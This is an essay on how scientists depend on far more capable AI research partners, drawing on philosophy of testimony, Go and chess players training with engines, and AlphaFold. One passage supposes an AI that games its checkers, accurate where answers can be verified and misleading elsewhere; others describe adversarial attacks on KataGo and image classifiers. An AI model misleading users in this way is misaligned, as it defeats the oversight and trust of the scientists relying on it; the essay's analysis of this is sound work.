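# Human scientists and far more capable AI research partners: authority, dependence and safeguards

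## What it means for a scientist to depend on a more capable partner

An AI research partner is a computer system that does part of the intellectual work of science, such as proposing hypotheses, writing proofs and programs, planning experiments and interpreting results. Scientists have always used instruments that outdo their senses or their arithmetic, but a research partner takes over tasks that a scientist would otherwise have done herself or given to a colleague. If it does them better than she can, she comes to believe things on the basis of its output. Philosophers call this epistemic dependence, which means believing something because another party has the evidence for it, when the believer lacks that evidence or cannot assess it.

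Imagine a chemist who has worked for five years with an AI system far more capable than she is. She asks it whether a compound will be stable, or which of two experiments she should spend the next month on. Its answers are usually right, and where she could check, they have been right more often than her own. When she asks for its reasons, she can follow the explanation for about a page before she gets lost. What should she believe when the system's answer differs from her own judgement? After five more years of working this way, will she still be able to tell when the system is wrong?

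As of October 2026, no AI system is superintelligent, meaning far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. Some systems are superhuman in a single field, such as chess or Go, and general-purpose models now do research in mathematics. The chemist's position is therefore real in some scientific fields and hypothetical in most others, and the best thinking about it long predates the technology.

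### Dependence among human specialists

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, began with a list of things he believed without having the evidence, among them that smoking causes lung cancer and that his irregular heartbeat had a particular medical explanation. In the general case he described, person A has made the necessary inquiry and has good reasons to believe a proposition. Person B has not made the inquiry but has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons. Hardwig held that B's belief in the proposition is then rational, even if B could never carry out the inquiry, cannot judge how well A did it, and would not understand the evidence if A presented it.

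B's reasons are odd, as Hardwig admitted. They concern A's competence and add nothing to the case for the proposition itself, which is exactly as strong after B hears of A's evidence as before. A chain of such reasons must therefore end with a person who has the evidence.

Hardwig thought it romantic to expect a responsible person to study every matter and make up her own mind. Anyone who tried would hold only crude and untested beliefs, because there is too much evidence to examine in one lifetime. The rational layperson therefore defers to experts. She may raise objections, but only someone with the expert's training can judge them, and she may have to accept that an objection fails even though it still looks sound to her. Hardwig did allow her to refuse to defer when she has grounds to think that the expert is biased, lying or covering for colleagues. He observed that such suspicions matter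 more to outsiders than to the expert's peers, because peers can test the argument directly and will discover the bias.

Scientists are laypeople in most of their own science. Hardwig's example was a 1983 physics article on charmed particles that had 99 authors. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and about 50 physicists spent roughly another 50 person-years collecting data. Groups in five places then went through millions of photographs to isolate 47 events. Many of the authors did not know how the team had arrived at a given number in the article. The experimentalists could not have revised the theory as their result might require, most theorists could not have run the experiment, and neither group could have built the apparatus. Collaborations have grown since. Scientific American's *Our Trust in Science Is Complicated* describes a paper on the mass of the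 Higgs boson with 5,154 authors, whose names and affiliations fill 24 of its 33 pages. *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* discusses how even mathematicians, who could in principle check everything, use published theorems without going through the details of the proofs.

Hardwig left open the question of who knows the result. Either a person can know something "vicariously", without having the evidence or perhaps fully understanding the claim, or only the community as a whole knows it.

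This sort of dependence usually does little harm, partly because it is mutual. The theorist needs the experimentalist's number, the experimentalist needs the theorist's revision, and both need the engineer. Each piece of understanding also belongs to a person who can explain it and has a reputation to lose. Researchers have rivals too. William Bugg, the physicist who explained the charm experiment to Hardwig, expected another group to produce a considerably better measurement within three years. Fraud still happens, and Hardwig noted that it horrifies researchers because each realises how much of his own work rests on work he has not verified.

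Most of these conditions weaken at once when a far more capable AI system replaces one of the human specialists. The system is opaque to the scientist, who cannot follow the steps by which it reached its result. If the result is wrong, there is no colleague who vouched for it. She may have nobody to ask about it, because perhaps no person understands it. A company usually owns the system, sets the terms of access and decides when to retire it. The scientist needs the system, but its work does not depend on her in the way a theorist's work depends on an experimentalist's. This is lopsided dependence, in which one side cannot check, replace or do without the other, and the other has no such need.

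### Trust, reliance and a partner nobody fully understands

How much of this dependence matters is disputed, and the dispute centers on the difference between trust and reliance. *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen 2023) starts from the view that scientists must trust their collaborators because they cannot double-check everything those collaborators do. Koskinen finds this view widely accepted among philosophers who study science as a collective activity. Following the philosopher Annette Baier, she holds that trust can be betrayed, whereas reliance can only be disappointed. For example, a climber can be betrayed by a partner who lets go of the rope on purpose, but only disappointed by a rope that snaps. On this view, trust fits only agents who can take responsibility for what they do.

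A biologist can rely on an ordinary instrument, such as a microscope, without understanding it because she trusts its designers, who do understand it. Koskinen argues that with many machine-learning systems, nobody has that understanding. She borrows the notion of *essential* opacity from the philosopher Paul Humphreys. A process is essentially opaque to someone if, given the kind of being they are, they could never know everything about it that bears on whether to believe its result. Developers face this opacity as much as users do, so a scientist who uses such a system has no one to trust who fully understands it.

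Koskinen gives the example of an experiment by Tom Brown and colleagues, who designed a small, psychedelic-looking printed patch. When the patch was placed in an ordinary scene, image classifiers labeled the scene a toaster, whatever else was in the picture. Anyone would catch that error, but Koskinen worries about equally serious errors that are harder to notice.

Juan M. Durán, at first with Nico Formanek, developed computational reliabilism, which holds that scientists can justify relying on an algorithm with evidence from outside it: tests against known cases, checks that the results survive changes to the set-up, the history of its use and the judgement of experts. Koskinen grants that this describes well what scientists do, but objects that it leaves out responsibility altogether.

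Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, argues against her using the example of AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. He argues that scientists can rely on an opaque system without trusting someone who understands it, as long as tests have established its reliability in the context at hand and the researchers who ran those tests deserve trust. Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, adds that demanding full transparency may hold AI to a stricter standard than people apply to purely human science, and that developers can be responsible for a system whose inner processing they cannot follow. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, likewise argues that a sound inductive record can justify trusting an AI system that nobody can explain.

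Ortmann seems to be right about protein structures, but his chain of reasons ends with weaker evidence than Hardwig's. Hardwig's ended with a person who had the evidence for the claim itself, while Ortmann's ends with a person who has evidence that the system is usually right about claims of that sort. Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, illustrate the weakness with a doctor who relies on an opaque but reliable system. They argue that, from his perspective, his belief about the case in front of him could easily be false, so he does not know it, whatever the system's general record. By contrast, *The Epistemology of AI-driven Science* (2025) argues that AlphaFold's predictions are scientific knowledge, and that we should reject the idea that scientific knowledge cannot be strongly opaque. This is close to Hardwig's idea of the community as knower, except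 that here no member of the community has the evidence for the claim.

The phrase "in the context at hand" matters because AlphaFold2 does one task, while a general research partner answers whatever its user asks. *Foundation models for research* (Bruynseels, Asveld and van den Hoven, 2025) points out that a large model's reliability on one question does not guarantee its reliability on the next. It also describes a second layer of opacity, since companies often do not disclose how they trained a model. When Google DeepMind published AlphaFold3 without its source code, academics objected and some began work on open alternatives. The code followed six months later. The paper concludes that trust belongs to people and organisations, and that a model can at most be reliable.

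Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, questions the premise that human science needs trust. A baseball manager puts his best hitter in the line-up without trusting him to hit, since even the best hitters fail more often than they succeed. Scientists can treat one another the same way. On Machery's account, relying on a colleague means acting on the assumption that she *can* speak from good reasons and *tries* to, without assuming that she succeeds. He cites a senior scientist who stopped looking at a junior colleague's raw data after his first exciting results and later learned that he had made data up. Relying on him while watching for signs of competence and intention would have served her better than trusting him. Machery is writing about people. His first condition transfers easily to AI, because tests can measure whether a system *can* give well-founded answers, but it is much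 less clear what would count as evidence that it tries to.

Koskinen makes one further argument, which may be the most useful for thinking about research partners. Defenders of opaque AI argue that human minds are opaque too, since no one can trace how a mathematician came by her idea. Koskinen agrees, but replies that scientists have never accepted the mathematician's mental processes as a justification. They require a separate, public one that others can scrutinise. For the same reason, she sees no harm in an opaque system that only suggests hypotheses which people then establish by other means. Her criticism is aimed at simulations and image classifiers, which output only a result. A research partner that writes out a proof or an argument does supply something public. Her objection still applies where the written argument is too long or too hard for any human to assess, or where the system's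 track record is the only argument for the result.

### Replacing one's judgement or adding to it

Even if the AI's track record is excellent, the chemist still has to decide what to do with her own opinion. An epistemic authority on a question is a source so much more reliable than oneself that its verdict is in itself a reason for belief. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's verdict should *preempt* one's own reasons, which means replacing them rather than being weighed alongside them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) examines this doctrine as applied to machines. The main argument for the doctrine appeals to the authority's track record, and a simple calculation shows its force.

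Suppose a scientist and an AI each answer the same 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The scientist is right 70% of the time and the AI 95%, and their errors are independent. Both are right on 665 questions (0.70 × 0.95 × 1,000) and both are wrong on 15 (0.30 × 0.05 × 1,000). They disagree on the other 320, where the AI is right on 285 and the scientist on 35, so she is right in about 11% of disagreements. If she always follows the AI, she gets 950 questions right. If she follows her own judgement in a randomly chosen half of the disagreements, she gets 825 right. With no other information, she should go against the AI only when her own chance of being right on that question exceeds 95%.

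The arithmetic is sound, but the 95% was measured on questions whose answers people could establish, and a scientist wants a more capable partner mainly for questions where they cannot. If the AI's accuracy on those questions is only 60%, the scientist is right in about 61% of the disagreements, so deferring makes her worse off, and the record may show no sign of this. The calculation also assumes that the AI's errors are accidental. The system might instead be misleading its user, because its training rewarded answers that look right to a checker or because its owner has an interest in the result. Its answers could then be accurate wherever people can check them and wrong on the questions that matter. Human experts can mislead too, but Hardwig could rely on their peers to catch them.

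The assumption that their errors are independent is also doubtful, especially after years of working together. A scientist who has learned her field from the AI may have learned its mistakes. In the extreme case, she is wrong on every question that the AI gets wrong. The two then disagree on 250 questions out of 1,000, the AI is right on all 250, and its 50 errors are hidden because she agrees with it on those questions.

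Lange's own case against preemption rests on three older objections, which he thinks are more serious with AI. First, an authority may not have considered everything the layperson knows, and users are more likely to assume that it has if its record is impressive. Second, people raised under a bad authority have trouble noticing that it is bad, especially when the same kind of system also shapes what they read and shows no hesitation or self-doubt that might reveal the problem. Third, someone who discards her own reasons and accepts a bare verdict is left with no reasons of her own.

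He proposes a total evidence view, on which an authority's verdict is one strong reason to weigh along with all the others. In practice it comes to a rule with exceptions. The user defers by default, and withholds or revisits her deference in four circumstances:

- the question lies outside the domain in which people have validated the system;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring error;
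- a comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees;
- she has reasons of her own that the system plausibly did not take into account.

On those figures, as a defender of preemption will point out, weighing the two verdicts by their reliability never changes which answer comes out on top. But it does change the confidence in that answer, to about 98% where scientist and AI agree and 89% where they disagree, and that difference is useful. Of the AI's 50 errors, 35 fall among the 320 disagreements, so a laboratory with time to check a third of the answers should check those. A scientist who discards her own opinion, as preemption recommends, loses this way of finding the answers that are more likely to be wrong. It works only if she forms her opinion before she sees the AI's.

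The exceptions pose a more serious difficulty for Lange. Recognising that a question falls outside the validated domain, or that the system has overlooked something, takes expertise, and the wider the gap between the partners, the less of that expertise the human has. Hardwig's layperson could not judge whether her own objection was a good one, and a scientist facing a far superior system may be in the same position. Lange argues that his view protects against the loss of expertise because it obliges users to stay engaged. But users need continued expertise to follow his rule, and the rule does not supply it. He concedes that the account is demanding and that few current systems meet its requirements for deference, with narrowly focused and clinically validated medical imaging among the closest.

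### Three ways to check a superior partner

Both sides of that argument need a way to check whether the partner is right without relying on its word. Crooked Timber's *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise* (2026), prompted by an interview with the mathematician Terence Tao, argues that an answer is fragile if nobody can survey the steps behind it, and that at the research frontier somebody very skilled has to check it. There are three broad ways that person could check work beyond her own abilities, each with different weaknesses.

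A scientist can judge a more capable system's prediction by testing it. If the system predicts that a compound will be stable, she can make the compound and see whether it is. She doesn't need to know how the system reached its prediction, which is why even an opaque system can earn a reputation. Testing works well for claims that can be settled quickly and cheaply. It is of little use for a forecast about the next fifty years, or for choosing between explanations that predict the same observations. Nor does it help much with advice about which problem deserves a decade's work, because she can't see what would have happened if she had chosen differently.

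In mathematics and parts of computing, a scientist can have a proof checked by a proof assistant, which is software, such as Lean, that checks every logical step. The user first writes the definitions and the theorem in a formal language, in which every expression has one exact meaning. A person or an AI system then supplies the proof in the same language. The software also includes tools that search for steps and fill in routine ones. Bugs in these tools matter little, because everything they produce has to pass through the kernel, a small program that applies only the basic rules of the logic and rejects whatever does not follow from them. The scientist has to trust the kernel, the axioms and the computer the kernel runs on, but not the author of the proof. If she doubts the kernel, programmers can independently write a second one and run the same proof through it.

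The kernel establishes that the proof proves the formal statement, but a person must judge whether that statement expresses what the mathematician meant. In Lean's main mathematical library, for example, dividing a number by zero gives zero. This convention is harmless to people who know about it, but it can turn an intended claim into a different one unnoticed. A worse mistake is to define a class of objects by conditions that nothing can satisfy. Any claim about all members of an empty class is true, so the kernel will correctly accept the proof. Someone who knows the subject must therefore still read the definitions and the final statement. For a famous conjecture that may mean reading one page instead of a thousand, but for a new theory built on hundreds of new definitions, the reading is itself a research task.

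A theorem that passes the kernel is a verified finding, meaning that people have checked its correctness by accepted methods. It is an understood finding only if people can also explain, defend and contest it, and use its ideas elsewhere. A proof can pass every formal check without anyone gaining that understanding.

When no quick experiment or formal language is available to check the work, the scientist can ask independent critics, either people or other AI systems, to look for faults. The value of doing this depends almost entirely on the critics' independence. If three systems are each right 95% of the time and their errors are unrelated, their majority vote is right more than 99% of the time. If they learned the same mistakes from the same data, the vote is still right only 95% of the time, but their agreement makes the answer look much more convincing. Hardwig recognized the general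 limit of consulting more experts long before such systems existed. A patient who asks other physicians about her cardiologist has refined her dependence on experts but not escaped it. Researchers in scalable oversight, which studies ways for a weaker judge to evaluate a stronger system's work, are trying to find out how far this refinement can go.

Which of these checks scientists can use varies by field, as do the terms on which they get their AI partners. Discussions of "AI in science" tend to treat these situations as one, and four questions help to distinguish them: who chose the problem, who did the work, who could check it and how, and what the scientists could still do if the system were withdrawn. The last question is the easiest to neglect because its answer does not affect the results while the system is running. The answer depends partly on the system's owner, who may restrict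 access or retire a model, and partly on whether the scientists have kept doing enough of the work themselves to continue without it.

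## Go and chess professionals who train with superhuman programs

Professional chess and Go players have the longest experience of working with a partner that is better than they are. Chess players lost their lead in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The second game astonished him so much that he accused IBM of cheating. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* (Gobet and Sala, 2019) reports that he maintained the charge for nearly 20 years. Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19 × 19 grid to surround territory, has far too many possible games for a computer to search them all. People stayed ahead at Go until March 2016, when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the former world champion Lee Sedol 4–1. A later version beat the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, 3–0 in 2017. Ke concluded that "not a single human has touched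 the edge of the truth of Go". Within months, AlphaGo Zero, which had learned from the rules and from games against itself, beat that version 89–11.

Players could soon train with such programs at home. Leela, the first strong Go program open to the public, came out in February 2017, and many professionals now use KataGo, an open-source program by the American programmer David Wu. The player sets up a position, and KataGo lists the best moves it finds, with an estimated chance of winning after each but no reasons. ABC17 News describes one player who spends more than 70% of his training hours this way, and a professor who has taught for over 20 years and now considers AI essential to her lessons. AI Productivity's *A Decade After AlphaGo, Professional Go Players Train by Mimicking AI Moves*, a second-hand summary of a magazine feature from February 2026, claims that players now try to reproduce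 the program's moves as closely as possible instead of developing their own strategy.

Players disagree about what superhuman programs have done for them. Lee Sedol said that AlphaGo made him question human creativity and realize that he had to study more. Jiuheng He, who has played since childhood, told ABC17 News that a game used to be like a conversation with the opponent, but with AI "there's no more dialogue because I really cannot understand [its] logic".

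In a tournament, however, the professional has to play without the program. Every official game is therefore a small test of what experts could still do if the system were withdrawn, which makes Go and chess unusually good evidence on that question.

### Better moves after AlphaGo

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021, all from the first 60 moves of a game. For each one, the Go program KataGo chose its own move in the same position and estimated the player's chance of winning after each of the two moves. The quality of the human move was 100% minus the difference between these estimates. For example, if KataGo estimated a 52% chance after its own move and 49% after the professional's, the professional's move scored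 97%.

On this measure, quality hardly changed for 66 years and then rose sharply after 2016. Separate work cited in *Computers and chess masters*, a review, supports the finding in *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence*. It found a gain of about two percentage points per decision within two years of the first public program, which is a lot over many moves. Younger players gained considerably more than older ones.

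Shin and colleagues measured a game's novelty by how early it reached its first novel move, meaning one that produced a sequence found in no earlier game in the database. Such moves should come later as the database grows, and they did until AlphaGo, after which they suddenly began to come earlier. Novel moves also got better. Before AlphaGo, the average novel move scored about 0.61 points below a familiar one, after allowing for the player and the stage of the game. Afterwards familiar moves improved by 0.60 points and novel moves by 1.11, narrowing the gap to about 0.1.

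Had the players learned anything, or had they memorised the program's moves? Shin and colleagues ran several tests:

- They removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, and the remaining moves still improved.
- They looked at moves 21 to 50 separately. By move 21, 99% of games have left every earlier game in the database, yet quality rose there too.
- They looked only at replies to an opponent who had just departed from the program's line, and found the same rise.
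- They added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the database, dated just before AlphaGo, so that a copied move would no longer count as novel. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

None of these tests is conclusive alone. A player can memorise the program's second choice, which is often nearly as good, or study the usual mistakes and how to punish them. Even a position nobody has seen before may have a familiar pattern in one corner. But it is hard to explain all four results by memory, and Shin and colleagues seem right to conclude that memorisation cannot be the whole explanation.

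Comparing the years before and after 2016 cannot by itself show that the programs caused the improvement, but a natural experiment described in *Computers and chess masters* helps. Go players serving in the Korean army had no access to the new programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did.

It is less certain how far into a game the gains extend. *The ProfessionAl Go annotation datasEt (PAGE)* (2022) finds that professionals' agreement with AI grew mainly in the first 50 moves and much more slowly after that. In *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026) counted errors in games since 2016, defining an error as a move that loses at least three points by KataGo's estimate. While the outcome was still open, professionals made almost no errors in the first 40 moves, which they can prepare with the program,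 but their error rate rose to between 5% and 10% around moves 80 to 150 and approached 15% by moves 170 to 190. Programs playing in computer tournaments averaged about 2% throughout. Cerioli and colleagues suggest that complexity, fatigue and time pressure may explain the difference.

The same study contains evidence of a deeper change in how professionals play. Cerioli and colleagues measured "strategic tension", which is high when a single move can affect the fate of several groups of stones at once. Between 1980 and 2026, tension in professional games rose towards the engines' higher level. General improvement would not explain this, because among amateurs tension falls as players get stronger. Professionals seem to have learned to leave more of the board unsettled. They did not adopt simple habits of the tournament programs, such as playing closer to the edge. However, the rise began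 around 2008, when programs were improving but could not yet beat professionals, so superhuman advice cannot have started it.

### Do all players now open the same way?

Go professionals have long relied on *joseki*, standard corner sequences that leave both sides about equally well off. Choi, Kang and colleagues (*The dual edges of AI*, 2025) traced these sequences through nearly 70,000 professional games from 2003 to 2021. They defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in a corner. The earlier favorites quickly fell out of use. The pattern that replaced them as the most popular, which had almost never appeared before 2017, soon accounted for 18.7% of play.

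Variety shrank at the same time. The four most common patterns had made up 8–13% of the total for 15 years, then rose to 37%. A broader index of concentration, the sum of the squared shares of all patterns, rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to going from 200 equally popular patterns to 20. Players also spent less time on these openings and more on the later, unpredictable stages, which is a sensible use of preparation.

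Concentration rose most among the best players. By 2021, ten patterns covered 66.8% of play by the top tenth of professionals and 52.6% by the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that because the program does not explain its moves, only very strong players can work out why they are good. The figures would also fit a simpler explanation, that the best players copied the program more thoroughly.

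Over a longer period the change looks smaller. Beheim's *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* (2025) compares openings across four centuries and finds that the burst of change after AlphaGo was brief and historically modest, much smaller than the upheaval in the mid-twentieth century. *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (Youngblood, Mudd and colleagues, 2026) cites that work to point out that the diversity of openings peaked in the early 1980s. It then declined as many small groups of players merged into a few large ones, a process already under way before superhuman AI. Beheim's findings are compatible with those of Choi and colleagues, who measured corner patterns over only 19 years. Together the two studies suggest that programs sped up a convergence that better communication among players had begun.

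Chess shows a similar tendency. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) finds that on an online chess platform, players with more experience of AI feedback collectively use a less diverse set of openings. In *Mixture of Masters* (2026), 60% of the chess experts surveyed agreed that heavy reliance on AI had reduced differences in style, though the survey measured their opinions rather than actual play.

Some of this uniformity arises because people discover that certain moves are better. It becomes dangerous if the program is wrong, because everyone who learned from it will make the same mistakes and no rival school will be left to expose them.

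### Teaching grandmasters what AlphaZero had learned

Players who study a program's games have to guess at the ideas behind them, and they tend to recognise ideas they already have. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues instead tried to extract new ideas from inside AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that taught itself chess, and teach them to people. Their study is the most direct test so far of whether a superhuman system's knowledge can be taught to human experts.

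When AlphaZero considers a position, it explores many possible continuations and prefers one. Each position along the way produces a pattern of activity in its neural network, which researchers can write as a long list of numbers, *z*. Schut and colleagues looked for a second list, *v*, whose product with *z* was at least as high on the preferred continuation as on a rejected one at every step:

*v · z*(preferred) ≥ *v · z*(rejected)

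Many lists can satisfy this condition, so the researchers chose the one with the smallest total of absolute values, which makes most of its entries zero. The result is a candidate for a single idea that makes the preferred plan better. To find advanced ideas, they used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move.

They then filtered the candidates in two ways. First, an idea had to be teachable, meaning that an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero improved on new positions after training on examples of it. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. Second, the idea had to be new, meaning that patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it better than patterns from human games could. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2% of the original candidates.

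Four of the world's best players took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first solved a set of puzzles, four for each of three or four ideas. Then they studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's calculated continuations beside them, and finally they tried new puzzles based on the same ideas. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Schut and colleagues give percentages, which correspond to these numbers of puzzles:

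| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the four grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. All four improved, but one did so by only one puzzle, and the second set of puzzles may have been easier than the first. Schut and colleagues found that the weaker program learned much less from random AlphaZero positions, but they had no comparison group of grandmasters who studied random positions. We therefore can't tell whether the grandmasters learned specific ideas or just got a better sense of what AlphaZero tends to play. Nobody tested whether they remembered the ideas a month later or won more games with them.

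The players' comments are more persuasive than the scores. In one puzzle, AlphaZero prepared to push forward the pawns that sheltered its own king, which chess teachers usually warn against. The grandmaster missed the plan, but after studying it explained what the preparatory move achieved, though he or she called the pawn push "not natural". The same player solved none of the four puzzles on that idea at first and two of four new ones afterwards. The puzzles did not teach another idea, valuing space over material. A grandmaster who had found AlphaZero's move in an early puzzle rejected the corresponding move in a later one.

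At least some of the time, then, the players understood a finding and did not just verify it, although they had no explanation in words. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) concede in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, the published version of the study, that the ideas are difficult to name without oversimplifying them. A player may therefore be able to use an idea but pass it on only by showing examples.

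The experiment also leaves open how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The filters discarded almost all the candidates, which may have been noise, tricks that worked in one position, or sound ideas too hard to teach. Some of AlphaZero's strength is calculation, which, as Schut and colleagues note, nobody can transfer to a human. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) argues that an engine's evaluation often has limited value for a human player, because the advantage exists only for someone who can find a precise series of best moves. A grandmaster may do better with a slightly worse move that she knows how to follow up.

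### How weak play beat KataGo

Professionals use KataGo to judge their own moves, and two studies, by Shin and colleagues and by Cerioli and colleagues, used it to judge human play. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it did not play Go well. It led KataGo into serious blunders. Human experts could learn the method and use it to beat superhuman programs consistently without a computer's help.

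Wang and colleagues found that the core weakness persisted even in versions of KataGo trained to defend against the attack.

A program can be far better than every professional and still lose like this, because its record of wins measures how well it does in the situations it usually meets. Suppose it goes badly wrong in one position out of a million. It will almost never reach that position in ordinary games, so its record will be nearly perfect, but an opponent who knows the way there can reach it every time. The record doesn't show where such errors are. A scientist has no opponent steering her towards them, but she asks her AI partner about things that nobody has studied before, and could come across one by accident.

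A player who checked KataGo's verdict against another superhuman Go program could have received the same wrong answer, because Wang and colleagues' attack also worked on other such programs without further training.

None of this refutes the evidence that professionals have improved. The attack depends on an unusual kind of play, and KataGo's evaluations of ordinary professional moves are probably sound. But the studies used KataGo to evaluate the players' moves, so they could not have detected a mistake that players had learned from it.

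### Why science is harder than a game

Go's rules settle in advance most of what scientists have to argue about. They define the problem, so no player has to decide whether a question deserves ten years of work, and they determine who has won. AlphaGo Zero could learn without a teacher because every game it played against itself ended in a definite result, and people discovered KataGo's blunders because it lost. A professional who doubts the program's advice can easily play out the position many times. Many research questions take too long or cost too much to test this way.

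KataGo is open-source, so no company can take it away from the professionals who train with it. Professionals also have a strong reason to keep their own skills, since they must compete without help against opponents who will exploit any weakness. Laboratories have no equivalent of the tournament, so a scientist can use her AI partner every working day, and a period without it would usually look like wasted time.

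Finally, a Go player's mistaken belief about an opening harms hardly anyone except the player. If every professional adopted the same unsound corner pattern, some of them would lose games they should have won. When a scientist believes something false about a drug, other researchers build on that belief and patients take the drug, and most of them have no way to check whether the belief is true.

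## Biologists, AlphaFold and the companies behind the tools

Structural biologists, who work out the shapes of proteins, can judge whether a prediction is right almost as clearly as Go players can score a game. A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred, and it folds into a shape that largely determines what it does. Biologists can read the order of the amino acids cheaply from DNA, but finding the shape is slow. In crystallography, the most common method, a researcher grows crystals of the protein, fires X-rays at them, uses the scattered rays to map where the electrons are, and fits the atoms to that map. One protein can take months or years, and some never form usable crystals.

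AlphaFold2 predicts a protein's shape in minutes or hours. It compares the protein's sequence with related sequences from other species. If two places in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change in one has to fit the other. A neural network turns these clues into coordinates for the atoms. Google DeepMind trained it on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where experimenters had deposited structures for decades. The user gets only the coordinates, so she justifies relying on them as Ortmann did, by citing tests.

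### A blind contest for predictions

Those tests existed long before AlphaFold. The Critical Assessment of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP) is a contest that has run every two years since 1994. The organisers ask for proteins whose structures experimenters have solved, or soon will, but have not published. Competing teams receive only the sequences and submit their predictions before the structures become public. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the experimental structures.

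AlphaFold2 won the fourteenth contest in 2020 (Noble, 2026, *Thinking & Doing Science in the Age of AI*). Its typical error in the position of a protein's backbone was about 1 ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with almost 3 ångströms for the next best method.

The design of the contest matters as much as the score, because few AI systems have a record that depends so little on their developers' own claims. Google DeepMind did not choose the questions, and it could not have tuned the system to the answers, which were unpublished. Its rivals answered the same questions.

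But CASP covers only proteins whose structures experimenters could solve, typically fewer than about a hundred per round. The public database of AlphaFold predictions holds more than 200 million. For nearly all of these, no experimenter has checked the prediction or ever will, so the user has to judge whether her protein resembles those in CASP.

### What the confidence score tells a user

AlphaFold helps her somewhat with this by scoring each amino acid in a prediction from 0 to 100. The score, called pLDDT, estimates how well the prediction has placed that amino acid relative to its neighbours. The underlying measure uses the true distances from the amino acid to others within 15 ångströms. It averages the shares of those distances that the prediction reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 ångströms. For example, shares of 50%, 80%, 95% and 99% give a score of 81.

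AlphaFold has no true structure to compare with, so part of the network learned to estimate the score, and this estimate is called pLDDT. A pLDDT above 90 counts as very high confidence, while one below 50 often means that this stretch of the protein has no fixed shape. Because the score concerns only near neighbours, a protein made of two rigid halves can score above 90 throughout even when the halves sit at the wrong angle to each other. AlphaFold reports a separate estimate of that error, which users will miss if they look only at the picture coloured by pLDDT.

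In a 2023 paper whose title calls AlphaFold predictions "valuable hypotheses", Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues tested how far a biologist can rely on a very high confidence score. They compared predictions with 102 crystallographic maps calculated without the published protein models. They avoided the published maps because crystallographers usually use their model of a protein to improve the map, which then tends to agree with the model.

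On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the published models scored 0.86 on average against these maps and the predictions scored 0.56. Prediction error doesn't explain all of the gap, because proteins also bend a little depending on how they pack into a crystal. To allow for this, the team compared pairs of experimental structures of the same protein in different crystals. These typically differed by 0.6 ångströms, while predictions differed from experiment by 1.0 ångströms.

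Many predictions fitted the maps remarkably well, but about a tenth of the parts predicted with very high confidence had errors that made them useless for detailed work such as designing a drug. One reason is that AlphaFold2 leaves out much of a protein's surroundings, including the metal ions and small molecules that can change its shape when they bind. Terwilliger and colleagues concluded that biologists should treat the predictions as very useful hypotheses and confirm the details by experiment, especially where the protein touches something the prediction left out.

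Their advice fits the evidence well. The score lets a biologist see which parts of a prediction to doubt, which she couldn't do from the prediction alone, but she still can't tell which tenth of the confident parts is wrong. Noble warns that opaque models make it easier to accept a wrong conclusion, particularly one that agrees with the researcher's hypothesis. A biologist faces this risk when she finds the binding site she was hoping for in a region scoring 95.

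### Experimenters have kept working

Laboratories have so far kept determining protein structures by experiment, even though good predictions are now easy to get. If they stopped, they could lose the ability to check the predictions. The Protein Data Bank still gains well over 10,000 experimental structures a year. Google DeepMind cites a 2025 analysis by the Innovation Growth Lab, an innovation policy research group, which found that researchers who used AlphaFold2 submitted over 40% more new experimental structures, and that their structures were more likely to be unlike any already known. The 40% figure probably overstates AlphaFold's effect somewhat, because productive laboratories tend to adopt new tools early, but it is hard to reconcile with a collapse of experimental work.

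AlphaFold also makes experiments easier. Scattered X-rays give a crystallographer only half the information she needs to map a protein, but she can often fill in the rest from a good first guess at its shape, which AlphaFold supplies. Because single proteins are now easier to map, experimenters can spend more time on large assemblies, proteins in motion and how drugs bind.

Predicted structures have also made other kinds of research possible. According to the Innovative Genomics Institute, the laboratory of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, combined AlphaFold2 structures with older software to find previously unidentified Cas13 enzymes, which are related to those used in gene editing. Biologists usually look for such relatives by comparing sequences, but shape can reveal a relationship when the sequences have become too different for this to work.

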